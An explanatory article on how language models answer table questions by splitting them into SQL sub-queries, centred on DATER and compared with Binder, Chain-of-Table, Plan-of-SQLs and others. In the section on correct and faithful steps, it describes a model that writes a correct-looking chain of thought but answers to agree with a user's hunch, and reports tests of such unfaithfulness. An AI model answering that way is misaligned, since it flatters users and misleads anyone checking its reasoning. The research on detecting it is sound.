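# Breaking questions about tables and databases into executable queries: how language models do it and what the steps show about their reasoning

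## Tables, queries and written reasoning

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People use these models to ask questions about data, such as how many orders came in last month or which clinic had the longest waits. The data is usually stored in tables. A model can answer by splitting the question into smaller sub-questions that it has to answer first. It writes each one as a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from database tables, runs the queries, and builds the answer from the results. The ordered record of sub-questions, queries and results is called a trace. Much of the method's appeal is that anyone who doubts the answer can go through the trace. But a step may be incorrect, and the steps may have had little effect on the answer.

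### A table and some SQL

*Concepts*, a page in the manual for the database system PostgreSQL, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Every row has the same named columns, and each column holds one type of data, such as dates or numbers. SQL does not guarantee the order of the rows, so a query for "the first game" has to specify how the games are ordered. A database's schema gives the name of each table and the name and type of each column.

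A fictional table called `games` lists five ice hockey games. Its layout is close to that of an example hockey table in *Large Language Models are Versatile Decomposers* (Ye, Hui and colleagues, 2023).

| date | home | visitor | attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Feb | Columbus | Minnesota | 15,000 |
| 5 Feb | Minnesota | Detroit | 18,000 |
| 7 Feb | Minnesota | Dallas | 18,000 |
| 9 Feb | Dallas | Minnesota | |
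| 11 Feb | Minnesota Wild | Chicago | 17,000 |

The table lists the same team as "Minnesota" and, in the last row, "Minnesota Wild", and the attendance for 9 February is missing. The schema shows only a text column called `home` and a number column called `attendance`, so a model that receives only the schema cannot find out about the second spelling or the missing attendance.

A handful of SQL terms is enough to follow most queries:

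- `SELECT` names what to return: `SELECT visitor FROM games` returns the five visiting teams.
- `WHERE` keeps only the rows that meet a condition: `WHERE home = 'Dallas'` keeps the game of 9 February.
- `COUNT` returns how many rows there are: `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM games` returns 5.
- `GROUP BY` puts rows with the same value together and computes one result per group, for instance the number of games for each home team.
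- `JOIN` pairs rows of one table with matching rows of another, for instance each game with the address of the home team's arena.
- `NULL` marks a missing value, such as the attendance on 9 February.

PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions* explains that grouping by city gives one output row per city. Grouping `games` by `home` gives four rows, because the database treats Minnesota (two games) and Minnesota Wild (one game) as different teams.

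According to PostgreSQL's *Comparison Functions and Operators*, an ordinary comparison with `NULL` returns `NULL`, meaning "unknown", rather than true or false. A query for games with attendance below 16,000 therefore leaves out the game of 9 February, and so does a query for games with attendance of 16,000 or more. Averages also skip missing values. According to *avg(), count(), max(), min(), sum()*, in the manual for another database, Yugabyte, such functions silently ignore rows where the value is null. The average attendance in `games` is 17,000, calculated from only four games. Joins can lose rows in a similar way. In the example in PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables*, a weather record for the town of Hayward is missing from the result because the table of cities has no entry for Hayward. If a table of arenas listed the team only as "Minnesota", joining it to `games` would drop the game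 of 11 February. The database reports no error in any of these cases because it has done what the query specified.

### Three ways to answer a question

Suppose somebody asks whether Minnesota played at home more often than away. The right answer is yes, because Minnesota played three home games (5, 7 and 11 February) and two away games (2 and 9 February).

The simplest method is to give the model the whole table as text and have it answer directly. In *TabFact*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a system that does this, Table-BERT, to judge whether statements about Wikipedia tables are true. A template turns each row into something close to a sentence ("row one's game is 51; the date is February"). BERT, an early language model, then outputs a probability that the statement is true, and the system accepts the statement if the probability is above 0.5. The system judged 65.1% of the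 test statements correctly with the template, but only 50.4%, about chance, when the cells were strung together without it.

When a model reads a table directly and returns only a verdict, the only way to check the verdict is to do the work again. *TAPAS* (2020) describes a model that answers by selecting table cells or giving a number, and the selected cells at least show where in the table to look. An advantage of direct reading is that a model trained on a lot of text about hockey may well treat "Minnesota" and "Minnesota Wild" as one team without anybody writing a rule for it.

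The model can also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language before the answer. Here it might write, "Minnesota played three home games, on 5, 7 and 11 February, and two away games, on 2 and 9 February, so the answer is yes." A checker can compare each sentence with a five-row table in seconds, but this would be impractical with fifty thousand rows, because a sentence like "that makes 2,314 games" doesn't give a procedure that somebody else could repeat. Such sentences are also prone to error. Ye and colleagues observed that when a model breaks down a question about a table in this way, it easily produces statements that contradict the table, especially when they involve numbers.

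Or the model writes queries and a database runs them. Turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query goes by the name of text-to-SQL, and a query that answers just one sub-question is an intermediate query. The model might write two:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM games WHERE home = 'Minnesota'       result: 2
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM games WHERE visitor = 'Minnesota'    result: 2
```

Both counts are two, so the answer is no, which is wrong. The condition `home = 'Minnesota'` requires an exact match, and the row for 11 February fails it. Ye and colleagues criticise query-writing methods in general for missing the meaning of free text inside cells.

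Even so, this record is the best of the three for a checker to work with. The counting is reliable for any number of rows, anyone who has the table can rerun the queries, and a reader who knows about the second spelling can see the fault in the first line. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) favours records of this type for the same reason, that a checker can execute a program-like trace directly. But rerunning the query shows only that it returns 2. Somebody still has to judge whether 2 is the number of home games, which depends on what the question meant and what the cells mean.

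### Correct steps and faithful steps

A step is correct if it is right about the data and follows from the previous steps. Nwadike and colleagues call this validity, and also require the steps to agree with one another and with the conclusion. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated steps actually produced the answer, whether or not those steps are correct.

The pair of queries above shows steps that are incorrect but faithful, provided the model based its answer of no on the results, 2 and 2. Now suppose the user had added, "I'm fairly sure they were mostly at home." The model writes a correct chain of thought, counting three games against two, and answers yes. But it does so to agree with the user, and would have answered yes even if it had counted two against three. The steps are therefore unfaithful, because the answer did not come from them. Someone checking them would find no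 errors and would not learn what the model does when the user is wrong.

A reader cannot tell these cases apart from the text alone, so Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. In the example, an experimenter would replace "three games" with "one game" in the written reasoning and let the model finish. If the answer is still yes, the model probably did not use the written reasoning to reach it.

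*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of this kind on a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, using multiple-choice questions unrelated to tables. The tests compared an ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting a question into sub-questions. In one, the model wrote the sub-questions and their answers in a single pass. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a separate context that did not include the original question.

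| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, single pass | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answer changed after planted mistakes | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy with a biasing hint in the prompt (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Writing the reasoning as sub-questions was enough to make the answer follow the steps more closely, but it didn't make the model less susceptible to hints. The single-pass version was more susceptible than plain chain of thought, and only answering the sub-questions in separate contexts helped. This is mildly encouraging for databases, because a database that runs a query has no access to the user's hunch. However, the hunch is still available to the model that writes the query and to the one that turns the results into a final answer, which are usually the same model.

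The planted-mistake measure is rough because a model may correct the mistake without saying so, and then an unchanged answer doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful. Researchers also disagree about what a faithful explanation has to contain. Nwadike and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's argument that many tests are too strict because they require the written reasoning to mention everything that influenced the answer.

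### From logical forms to code

The idea of answering questions by executing queries is older than language models. Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a logical form, an expression in a formal language, and executes it on a database. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, Pasupat and Liang (2015) describe a trade-off in the early work. The first systems could answer complex questions, such as "What states border states that border states that border Florida?", but only over small databases on one subject. Later systems used Freebase, a very large general store of facts, but handled simpler questions. Pasupat and Liang wanted to combine broad coverage with complex questions, so they used tables from Wikipedia.

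Their system first converts the table into a graph in which rows are points and column headers label the links from rows to cell values. It then builds candidate logical forms from a small grammar, keeps the 200 best at each stage, and throws out nonsensical or redundant ones. For "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" the right candidate takes the rows whose country is Greece, picks the last of them and reads off the year. Each candidate z for a question x and a table graph w gets a probability

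p(z | x, w) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x, w, z)),

where φ is a long list of features, such as the word "last" in the question occurring together with the operation that picks a final row, and θ holds the weight of each feature. The system runs the most probable candidate and returns the result.

The system learned its weights from questions paired with answers, without correct logical forms. Training therefore raised the combined probability of all candidates that returned the right answer, whatever steps they used. On tables that were not in its training data, the system answered 37.1% of questions correctly, compared with 24.3% for a parser limited to lookups and counts.

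Researchers then gradually replaced more of the manual work with learning. *Neural Multi-Step Reasoning for Question Answering on Semi-Structured Tables* (2017) replaced the hand-made features with ones that a neural network learned. Chen and colleagues compared Table-BERT with a system that searches through programs built from about fifty functions, such as count, max and filter. Certain words in the statement narrow the search ("more" brings in the greater-than function), and a trained network picks among the programs that remain. This system scored 65.0%, about the same as Table-BERT, which reads the table instead of running a program. The program-based system was more consistent and gave a rationale for each verdict, but people had to write its functions by hand. It was also very sensitive to errors in matching names in the statement to cells, as in the Minnesota Wild problem.

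Large language models made most of this apparatus unnecessary. Ye and colleagues gave Codex, a model that writes code, a few worked examples in its prompt, and it wrote SQL for new questions with no special grammar or further training. In their system, DATER, the model writes a sub-question with a blank, and the system fills the blank with the result of a query.

### TabFact, WikiTableQuestions and execution match

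Chen and colleagues' TabFact dataset contains 118,275 statements about 16,573 Wikipedia tables, and the task is to decide whether the table supports or refutes each statement. The tables are small, with 14 rows on average. Paid workers first wrote true statements. Simple ones covered a single row, while complex ones, which paid more, involved several rows and operations such as counting or finding a maximum. Workers then rewrote true statements into false ones of similar style and length. They couldn't simply insert "not" or "never", because a model could learn to spot those words without using the table. This precaution worked, since a version of BERT that saw only the statements scored 50.5%. Human judges scored 92.1% on a smaller test set, and Ye and colleagues reported the first result above that level in 2023.

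A TabFact statement often combines several claims. One statement about a table of congressional races in California is that there are five candidates in total, two of them Democrats and three Republicans. Checking it requires three counts, and the whole statement is false if any of the three numbers is wrong. Statements like this are well suited to being split into separate claims. But there are only two possible verdicts, so a system that has completely misunderstood the statement still has an even chance of being right.

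WikiTableQuestions, a dataset from Pasupat and Liang, requires systems to produce actual answers. It has 22,033 questions on 2,108 Wikipedia tables, and no table appears in both the training and the test portion. Workers wrote the questions under prompts such as "The question should require calculation". Other workers answered them, and the researchers kept only the questions, about 69%, for which at least two people agreed on the answer. In a sample of 200 questions, only 13.5% could be answered just by looking up a cell. A typical harder question, on a table of Olympic Games, is how many more participants there were in 1900 than in the first year. The table lists 24 nations for 1900 and 14 for 1896, so the answer is 10. Other researchers later had workers split some of the most intricate questions by hand into sequences of questions. According to *TAPAS*, the resulting dataset, SQA, has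 6,066 sequences averaging 2.9 questions each.

WikiTableQuestions supplies right answers and no right queries, so Pasupat and Liang scored their system on the answer alone. Text-to-SQL benchmarks commonly add a reference query, the query that the benchmark's authors treat as correct. Execution match is the test that passes a model's query if its result equals the reference query's result on a given database. For Minnesota's home games the reference might be

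```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM games WHERE home IN ('Minnesota', 'Minnesota Wild')
```

which returns 3. The query with `home = 'Minnesota'` returns 2 and fails. A query with `home LIKE 'Minnesota%'`, which accepts any name that begins with "Minnesota", returns 3 and passes. Comparing results rather than wording makes sense because there are many ways to write the same query, although a faulty query also passes whenever its result happens to coincide with the right one.

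## How parse-execute-fill works

The example of Minnesota's home and away games comes from Ye and colleagues, who introduced parse-execute-fill under the name "parsing-execution-filling" and built their system, DATER, around it. A language model writes a sentence with a blank where a number belongs, then translates the sentence into an SQL query. A database runs the query, and the result goes into the blank. Once every blank has a number, the model reads the completed sentences and answers the original question.

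### DATER's stages

DATER has six stages. Codex does four of them, each time with a prompt that contains a few worked examples of that task.

| Stage | Input | Output | Model or program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose rows and columns | Whole table, question | Shortened table | Model |
| Write sub-questions | Whole table, question | Sentences with blanks | Model |
| Translate | Whole table, sentences with blanks | SQL queries | Model |
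| Run | Whole table, queries | Results | Program (database) |
| Fill | Sentences with blanks, results | Completed sentences | Program |
| Answer | Shortened table, completed sentences | Answer | Model |

Suppose DATER has to judge the statement "Minnesota played at home more often than away" against the five-row `games` table. The model first selects the relevant rows and columns. All five games involve Minnesota, so a good selection keeps every row but can drop the date and attendance columns, which shrinks the table from 20 cells to 10. On WikiTableQuestions, this stage cut the average table from 164 cells to 56. Ye and colleagues wanted smaller tables because earlier work had found that language models performed poorly on tables with more than about 30 rows.

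Choosing columns can take knowledge of the world. For example, checking the TabFact statement that Denver never lost more than one game in a row during November requires the score column, which the statement doesn't mention. A rule-based method picked only the date column, while DATER picked the team, the date and the score. However, the model has to read the whole table before it can shorten it, so this stage doesn't help when a table is too long for the model's input. *TabSQLify* (2024) reports that DATER, running on ChatGPT, answered only 34.6% of questions correctly when the table was longer than 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

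Next the model writes the sub-questions. In DATER these are really statements with a gap:

```
Minnesota played at home {...} times.
Minnesota played away {...} times.
```

Neither sentence makes the comparison. That has to wait for the last stage. The model then translates each sentence into SQL, and the database runs the queries:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM games WHERE home LIKE 'Minnesota%'       result: 3
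SELECT COUNT(*) FROM games WHERE visitor LIKE 'Minnesota%'    result: 2
```

The `LIKE` pattern also matches "Minnesota Wild". The model has a chance to write such a pattern because DATER gives it the whole table at this stage, not just the schema. But it may still write a query that requires an exact match, like the queries Ye and colleagues print for their own hockey table.

DATER fills the blanks with the results: "Minnesota played at home 3 times. Minnesota played away 2 times." In the last stage, the model receives these sentences and the ten-cell table and judges the statement. Three is more than two, so the statement is true. With exact matches, the model would have judged it false, and the recorded steps would have looked just as orderly.

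DATER runs its queries on the whole table, not the shortened one. If the model wrongly dropped the row for 11 February at the start, the query would still count three home games. The model would then have to answer from a sentence that gives three and a table that lists two, and DATER has no rule for choosing between them.

### Why the numbers start out blank

One question Ye and colleagues took from WikiTableQuestions is how many listings a table has for Barrington, Farmington and Rochester combined. With an ordinary chain of thought, Codex wrote 1+1+1=3. The addition is right, but the last 1 should be 3 because Rochester has three listings.

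DATER had the model write a sentence for each town with the number missing, such as "the number of listings from rochester is {...}", and then a query for each sentence. The table's name is `w`, and the column name needs quotation marks because it contains spaces:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM w WHERE "city or town" = 'barrington'    result: 1
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM w WHERE "city or town" = 'farmington'    result: 1
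SELECT COUNT(*) FROM w WHERE "city or town" = 'rochester'     result: 3
```

From the completed sentences the model gave the answer 5, which is correct.

A model that is writing "the number of listings from Rochester is" has to put something after "is", even if it hasn't counted the listings, and a small number will always look plausible there. If that number is wrong and the model uses it in a later sum, adding correctly won't fix the error. With a blank, the model states what needs counting and leaves the count to the database. The blank also makes the sentence easier to translate into a query, since it now describes a single missing value that a short query can return.

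Statements that need checking cause a further problem because they already contain an answer that the model can copy. One TabFact statement is that the golfers Pádraig Harrington and Graeme McDowell are both from Northern Ireland. In its chain of thought, Codex repeated this as two sentences, one for each golfer, and accepted both without checking them. DATER's queries counted the rows with each player's name and "northern ireland" as the country. The counts were 0 for Harrington and 1 for McDowell, and the model correctly rejected the statement.

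Another statement is that the football club Atlético Ciudad played 28 matches "with an average of less than 0.61". Codex wrote that the club played 28 matches and that its average was 0.61, and then judged the statement true. The verdict contradicts this reasoning, since 0.61 is not less than 0.61, but checking the two claims against the table would not have revealed the error. DATER's first query added up the club's matches and returned 28. Its second counted the club's rows with an average below 0.61 and returned 0, and the model answered "false".

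DATER keeps 0.61 in its second sentence because it blanks out only the value the query has to find. The 0.61 is a threshold from the original statement, and without it the query would have no condition to apply.

This case also shows that a filled-in sentence can misdescribe what the query counted. In the completed sentence, Atlético Ciudad played 0 matches with an average of less than 0.61, but the query counted table rows, not matches. The difference is harmless when the result is 0. If the club had one row, with an average of 0.50, the query would have returned 1. The model would then have read that the club played 28 matches and also that it played 1 match with an average of less than 0.61, and it would have had to work out that the 1 meant "yes".

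The 0 for Harrington is ambiguous in another way. Harrington is from Ireland, so a row that gives that country would produce a 0. A table that spells his first name without the accent would also produce a 0, whatever country it lists. A second query for his name alone would distinguish the two cases, but DATER didn't run one.

Ye and colleagues call the completed sentences "reliable sub-questions". Running the query to get the number is reliable, but translating the sentence into a query is not, because the model still does that step.

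### What the model still does

Ye and colleagues describe the model's four stages as predictions. With slightly simplified symbols, they are:

- p(rows, columns | T, Q, C₁)
- p(B | T, Q, C₂)
- p(S | T, B, C₃)
- p(A | T′, F, C₄)

T is the whole table, Q is the question and each C is a set of worked examples. B is the sentences with blanks, S the SQL queries, T′ the shortened table, F the filled sentences and A the answer. Each line is a probability because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. Between the third and fourth lines, the database runs S on T to get the numbers that fill the blanks in B, which gives F.

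The second line determines what gets checked. If it covers only two of the three counts in the statement about congressional candidates, no query will test the third, and the query results won't show that a sub-question is missing. To catch the omission, someone checking the trace has to compare the sub-questions with the original statement.

The order of the stages also limits the sub-questions. *Chain-of-Table* (2024) describes DATER's steps as fixed, and the model writes its sentences before the database has returned anything. This works when the sub-questions are independent, as they are in all the worked cases. But if somebody asks how many games Minnesota's first visitor played in total, the model can't name that team in its second sentence until it has the result of the first. It would have to combine both steps in one longer query, which is harder to write and to check.

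Translating a question into a query requires judgement about how the table records things. In another worked case, the question is whether a team finished fifth or seventh more often in the regular season. Codex's chain of thought counted one fifth-place finish and two seventh-place finishes, so its answer was wrong. DATER's queries used the patterns `'%5th%'` and `'%7th%'`, which match any cell containing those characters. They returned 3 and 2, and the model correctly answered "5th". The pattern `'%5th%'` also matches "15th", so it would give the wrong count for a team that had finished 15th.

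In the last stage, the model also does any remaining arithmetic itself. SQL can add 1, 1 and 3 for the three towns and compare 3 with 2 for Minnesota, but no query did either. The model could therefore make a mistake here, though the risk is low with numbers this small. The model also doesn't have to use the filled sentences. It has the shortened table too, and for `games` it could reach the right verdict by counting the rows itself. So even when the trace and the answer are both correct, the answer may not have come from the queries.

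DATER compensates for some of the variation in the model's output with self-consistency, in which the model does the same task several times and the system keeps the most common result. *Chain-of-Table* notes that DATER does this at every step. *ProgramTab* (2026) reports that DATER generates 100 responses per question and takes over ten seconds on average, compared with four responses and four seconds for *ProgramTab*'s own method. According to *TabSQLify*, 20 responses go into the final answer, which leaves about 80 for the earlier stages.

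Ye and colleagues print one set of sentences and queries for each worked case, so it isn't clear how far the responses agreed. The trace would look the same after a vote of 11 "true" to nine "false" as after a unanimous one.

### Results with Codex

DATER's published scores came from code-davinci-002, a version of Codex that is no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists it twice, with shutdown dates in March 2023 and January 2024. *TabSQLify* therefore had to copy the Codex scores from earlier papers, and it reports lower scores for DATER with ChatGPT than with Codex.

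Ye and colleagues tested DATER on 2,024 TabFact statements and 4,344 questions from WikiTableQuestions. They also ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| | TabFact, all | TabFact, simple | TabFact, complex | WikiTableQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 72.6 | – | – | 47.6 |
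| DATER | 85.6 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 65.9 |
| DATER without row and column selection | 81.8 | 86.9 | 76.8 | 63.9 |
| DATER without sub-questions | 81.9 | 90.0 | 74.1 | 61.4 |

DATER raised Codex's score by 13.0 points on TabFact and 18.3 on WikiTableQuestions. It helped models trained specifically for tables much less. Ye and colleagues gave DATER's shortened tables and filled sentences to PASTA, a model that other researchers had trained to check statements against tables, and its TabFact score rose from 90.8% to 93.0%. PASTA with this help beat the human score of 92.1%, which Codex did not. OmniTab, a model trained to answer questions about tables, gained only 1.3 points on WikiTableQuestions.

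Removing the sub-questions lowers accuracy by 5.9 points on complex TabFact statements and 1.2 on simple ones. This is expected if the blanks help mainly with numbers, because complex statements are the ones that involve counting or comparing across rows. The drop on simple statements amounts to only about a dozen out of roughly a thousand, which could be chance.

WikiTableQuestions doesn't show the same pattern, with a loss of 4.6 points on simple questions and 4.4 on complex ones. But Ye and colleagues used length to separate simple questions from complex ones, and a short question can easily require a count. A third dataset, FeTaQA, fits the explanation better. Its answers are whole sentences and seldom need calculation. Removing the sub-questions barely changed DATER's score for overlap with human-written answers (from 30.92 to 30.73), while removing row and column selection lowered it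 to 28.46.

The ablation can't show how much of the benefit comes from the database, because when Ye and colleagues removed the sub-questions, they also removed the queries and their results. It doesn't include a version in which the model writes the same sentences and fills in the numbers itself. Some or even most of the 5.9 points could therefore come from splitting the statement rather than from executing queries. The Barrington case and others like it suggest that execution matters, but they are individual examples.

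The gains from DATER's two parts overlap. On TabFact, either part alone raises Codex's accuracy from 72.6% to about 82%, and using both raises it to 85.6%. Some of the improvement may come from DATER's voting instead, if Codex alone answered each question only once.

Codex may have seen the test data. Ye and colleagues dismiss this possibility on the grounds that its training data contained no tables, but that is hard to accept because both datasets use tables from Wikipedia and, by their own account, such models train mainly on web pages and code. Familiarity with the tables would probably also have helped Codex when used alone, so it casts more doubt on the scores than on the differences between them.

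### The claim that DATER is interpretable

Ye and colleagues also present DATER as interpretable "to some extent", meaning that a person can trace how it arrived at an answer. Their version of the Minnesota example suggests how the filled sentences can be useful. The statement is about the Minnesota Wild's whole 2007–08 season, and the queries return 6 home games and 8 away games.

Those two numbers make the statement false. But a reader who knows that a National Hockey League team plays 82 games in a regular season will notice that 14 is far too few. The counts match the team's schedule for February 2008 alone. Over the full season it played 41 games at home and 41 away, so the statement is false for the season as well. The answer was right for the season only by luck, since in a different month the team might have played mostly at home. The word "false" alone would not have shown that the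 counts covered only part of the season.

The paper supports the claim with seven examples, three about choosing columns and four about sub-questions. In all four sub-question examples, Codex's chain of thought leads to a wrong answer and DATER's queries lead to the right one. None of them shows a trace behind a wrong answer from DATER, which is the kind a checker would most need to recognise. Ye and colleagues also did not test whether people could use the traces to find mistakes, though other researchers later did.

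## Which steps the program does and which the model does

In DATER, the model picks out the relevant part of the table, the database does the counting, and the model gives the answer. Other systems divide the work differently, which affects how much of an answer a checker can trace. Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, compare designs by whether the system splits the question, whether a model or a program transforms the table, and whether a model or a program produces the final answer.

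### Six designs on one question

Suppose a user asks how many of Minnesota's home games in the `games` table drew more than 16,000 people. The right answer is three (those on 5, 7 and 11 February), but a query that doesn't match the spelling "Minnesota Wild" returns two. The traces below are illustrations in simplified notation, not recorded outputs. An asterisk marks each step where the model makes a choice without a stated reason.

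The simplest design is a single text-to-SQL query:

```
* Model writes:      SELECT COUNT(*) FROM games
                     WHERE home = 'Minnesota' AND attendance > 16000
  Database returns:  2
```

The system doesn't split the question. The database selects the rows that meet the two conditions and produces the answer, and anyone can see what those conditions are. But there are no intermediate steps between the question and the query, so a checker has to judge the whole query at once.

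Binder, a 2023 system, puts calls to the model inside the program. The model first writes a program, the system makes further model calls to handle the difficult parts, and an interpreter runs the result (Wang, Gan and Qi, *TabSD*, 2025).

```
* Model writes:      SELECT COUNT(*) FROM games
                     WHERE ask_model('Is this Minnesota?', home) = 'yes'
                     AND attendance > 16000
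* Model answers:     Columbus: no. Minnesota: yes. Dallas: no.
                     Minnesota Wild: yes.
  Database returns:  3
```

Here the model uses its knowledge of hockey to solve the spelling problem. It doesn't explain why it treats "Minnesota Wild" as Minnesota, and if it had answered "no", the program would still have run without an error and returned 2. But the unexplained judgement covers only one column, and a person can check the four short answers quickly.

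Chain-of-Table uses a small set of named operations, such as selecting rows or sorting, instead of SQL. The model chooses an operation and its arguments, and a program applies it to the table. These two steps repeat until the model ends the sequence and answers from the resulting table.

```
* Model chooses:     select_row(2, 3, 5)
  Program returns:   the games of 5, 7 and 11 February
* Model answers:     3
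```

The row numbers are right, but the trace doesn't show which conditions the rows meet. If the model had chosen only rows 2 and 3, a checker couldn't tell whether it had missed the second spelling or misread the attendance. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which Chain-of-Table selects an irrelevant row in this way, but they still class both Chain-of-Table and DATER as systems in which a program transforms the table. A program does remove the unwanted rows, but in both systems the model chooses which rows to keep.

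Nguyen and colleagues designed their own system, Plan-of-SQLs, to avoid such choices. The model first writes a plan in ordinary language. Each step may contain at most one condition, on at most one column. The model then translates the steps into SQL one by one. Each query runs on the table the previous query returned, and the last query returns the answer.

```
* Model plans:       1. Select rows where the home team is Minnesota.
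                     2. Select rows where attendance is above 16,000.
                     3. Count the rows.
  Step 1 in SQL:     SELECT * FROM games WHERE home = 'Minnesota'     2 rows
  Step 2 in SQL:     SELECT * FROM table1 WHERE attendance > 16000    2 rows
  Step 3 in SQL:     SELECT COUNT(*) FROM table2                      2
```

Only the plan has an asterisk, because each sentence in it gives the reason for one query. The answer in this trace is wrong, but the error is easy to find because step 1 should have left three rows. However, Nguyen and colleagues show users only the sentences and highlighted table cells, because the SQL tended to overwhelm people. They regard each sentence as equivalent to its query, but in this trace the two differ because the query misses the game of 11 February. To find the error without the SQL, a user would have to notice that the last row isn't highlighted.

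Nguyen and colleagues report that most of the system's errors begin in the plan, where the model leaves out a condition or puts the steps in the wrong order. Suppose the question is which team visited Minnesota first. A plan that selects the earliest game and then looks for Minnesota's home games would find nothing, because the earliest game was in Columbus.

Before a database runs an SQL query, it turns the query into a plan made of simple operations. Query Plan Language (QPL) bases its steps on these operations, which *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (Eyal, Bachar and colleagues, 2023) reduced to nine, including reading a table, filtering, sorting, joining and aggregating (such as counting or averaging). A model writes the QPL plan, and each step can run by itself.

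```
* Model writes:      #1 = Scan games, keep rows where home = 'Minnesota'
                     #2 = Filter #1, keep rows where attendance > 16000
                     #3 = Aggregate #2, count the rows
  Database returns:  2
```

QPL looks a lot like Plan-of-SQLs, but the model writes all the steps before seeing any results, and no separate sentence explains each step. A QPL step can also combine the results of two earlier steps. Eyal and colleagues' example asks for the official language of the country whose head of state is Beatrix. One step finds the country, two more find the official languages of all countries, and a join combines the results.

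*Chain-of-Query* (Sui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a query one clause at a time. It gives the model the table's name, its columns and a few sample rows instead of the whole table. The database runs each version of the query, and the model decides whether the result is sufficient or the query needs another clause. If a new clause causes an error that the model can't fix, the system goes back to the last version that ran.

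```
* Model writes:      SELECT home, attendance FROM games       5 rows
* Model adds:        WHERE home LIKE '%Minnesota%'            3 rows
* Model stops:       the result is sufficient
* Model answers:     3
```

When the model has to repair a condition, its instructions encourage loose matches such as `LIKE`, which make it more likely to find the Minnesota Wild. But no query in this trace tests whether attendance was above 16,000. The model applies that condition by reading three numbers, which it could do reliably here but not with three thousand rows.

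Sui and colleagues deliberately leave the last step to the model. They want SQL to do mechanical work such as filtering and arithmetic, and the model to do the comparison and inference. One of their examples asks whether the tennis player Fabrice Santoro won more often at the Australian Open or at Wimbledon. The table stores his win–loss record at each tournament as text, "22–18" and "11–14". A competing system, MAG-SQL, wrote a long query to extract the wins from these strings. Chain-of-Query retrieved the two records and had the model compare them. The model's comparison can't be rerun like a query, but anyone who sees both records can easily check it.

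A trace can contain SQL that never produced a result. In Wang and colleagues' system, TabSD, the model writes a query, and a parser extracts its column names, conditions and values. The system uses these to cut down the table, and a model then answers from the remaining data. If the query contains `COUNT(*)`, the model that answers has to do the counting, because no database does it.

### Accuracy and cost

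Nguyen and colleagues tested several of these designs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models widely used in 2024. Each pair of scores in the table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-3.5, then with GPT-4o-mini. The last two columns show the number of model calls and database queries per question on WikiTableQuestions. Only the last four of the six methods split the question.

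| Method | Table transformed by | Answer from | TabFact | WikiTableQuestions | Model calls | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the table | – | Model | 70.5 / – | 51.8 / – | – | – |
| Single SQL query | Program | Program | 64.7 / – | 52.9 / – | – | – |
| Binder | Model and program | Program | 79.2 / 84.6 | 56.7 / 58.9 | 50 | 50 |
| DATER | Program | Model | 78.0 / 81.0 | 52.8 / 58.8 | 100 | 20 |
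| Chain-of-Table | Program | Model | 80.2 / 84.2 | 59.9 / 55.6 | Up to 25 | 5 |
| Plan-of-SQLs | Program | Program | 78.3 / 82.7 | 54.8 / 59.3 | 4 | 2 |

With GPT-3.5, Plan-of-SQLs beat a single SQL query by 13.6 points on TabFact but by only 1.9 on WikiTableQuestions. Restricting every step to SQL reduces its accuracy little compared with other systems. With GPT-4o-mini, it came within two points of the best system on TabFact and had the highest score on WikiTableQuestions, where it led Binder and DATER by only half a point, or about 20 questions.

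The difference in the number of model calls is much larger. Binder, DATER and Chain-of-Table repeat some or all of their steps and take a vote, while Plan-of-SQLs does each step once. It makes four calls, two for planning and two for writing SQL. Four is presumably a typical figure, because a plan with three steps needs three calls to write the SQL. Binder's 50 calls are all attempts at writing the program, so the count seems to leave out the calls that those programs make when they run.

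When the SQL fails to execute, Plan-of-SQLs has a model answer the question directly. This happened for 3.16% of TabFact statements and 13.58% of WikiTableQuestions questions, or roughly 64 and 590 cases. The scores in the table include these answers. Nguyen and colleagues write that the system guarantees complete faithfulness because the executed SQL produces the answer, but that can't be true when the SQL failed. A user needs to know when the model has answered directly, because any steps shown did not lead to the answer.

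Chain-of-Query wasn't part of this comparison. Sui and colleagues report that it scored 74.8% on WikiTableQuestions with GPT-3.5, well above every score in the table, and 84.9% with the newer GPT-4.1. It makes an average of 7.6 model calls per question, and its design limits them to 22. The size of its lead is uncertain, because Sui and colleagues copied the GPT-3.5 scores for Binder and DATER from an earlier paper and list a test set of 2,273 questions, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used 4,344. But when all three methods used GPT-4.1, Chain-of-Query beat both direct reading (71.0%) and a single SQL query (70.8%) by about 14 points.

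### Parallel and sequential sub-questions

DATER's sub-questions are parallel in that none depends on another's result, so an error in one doesn't spread to the others. The steps in Plan-of-SQLs are sequential, and each starts from the table the previous step produced.

Many questions don't split into independent parts, including the one about Minnesota's well-attended home games. A system could ask how many home games Minnesota played and how many games drew more than 16,000 people. The answer to both is three, but that leaves open whether one, two or three games meet both conditions. Both conditions have to apply to the same rows, so the second step needs the rows from the first, not just the count.

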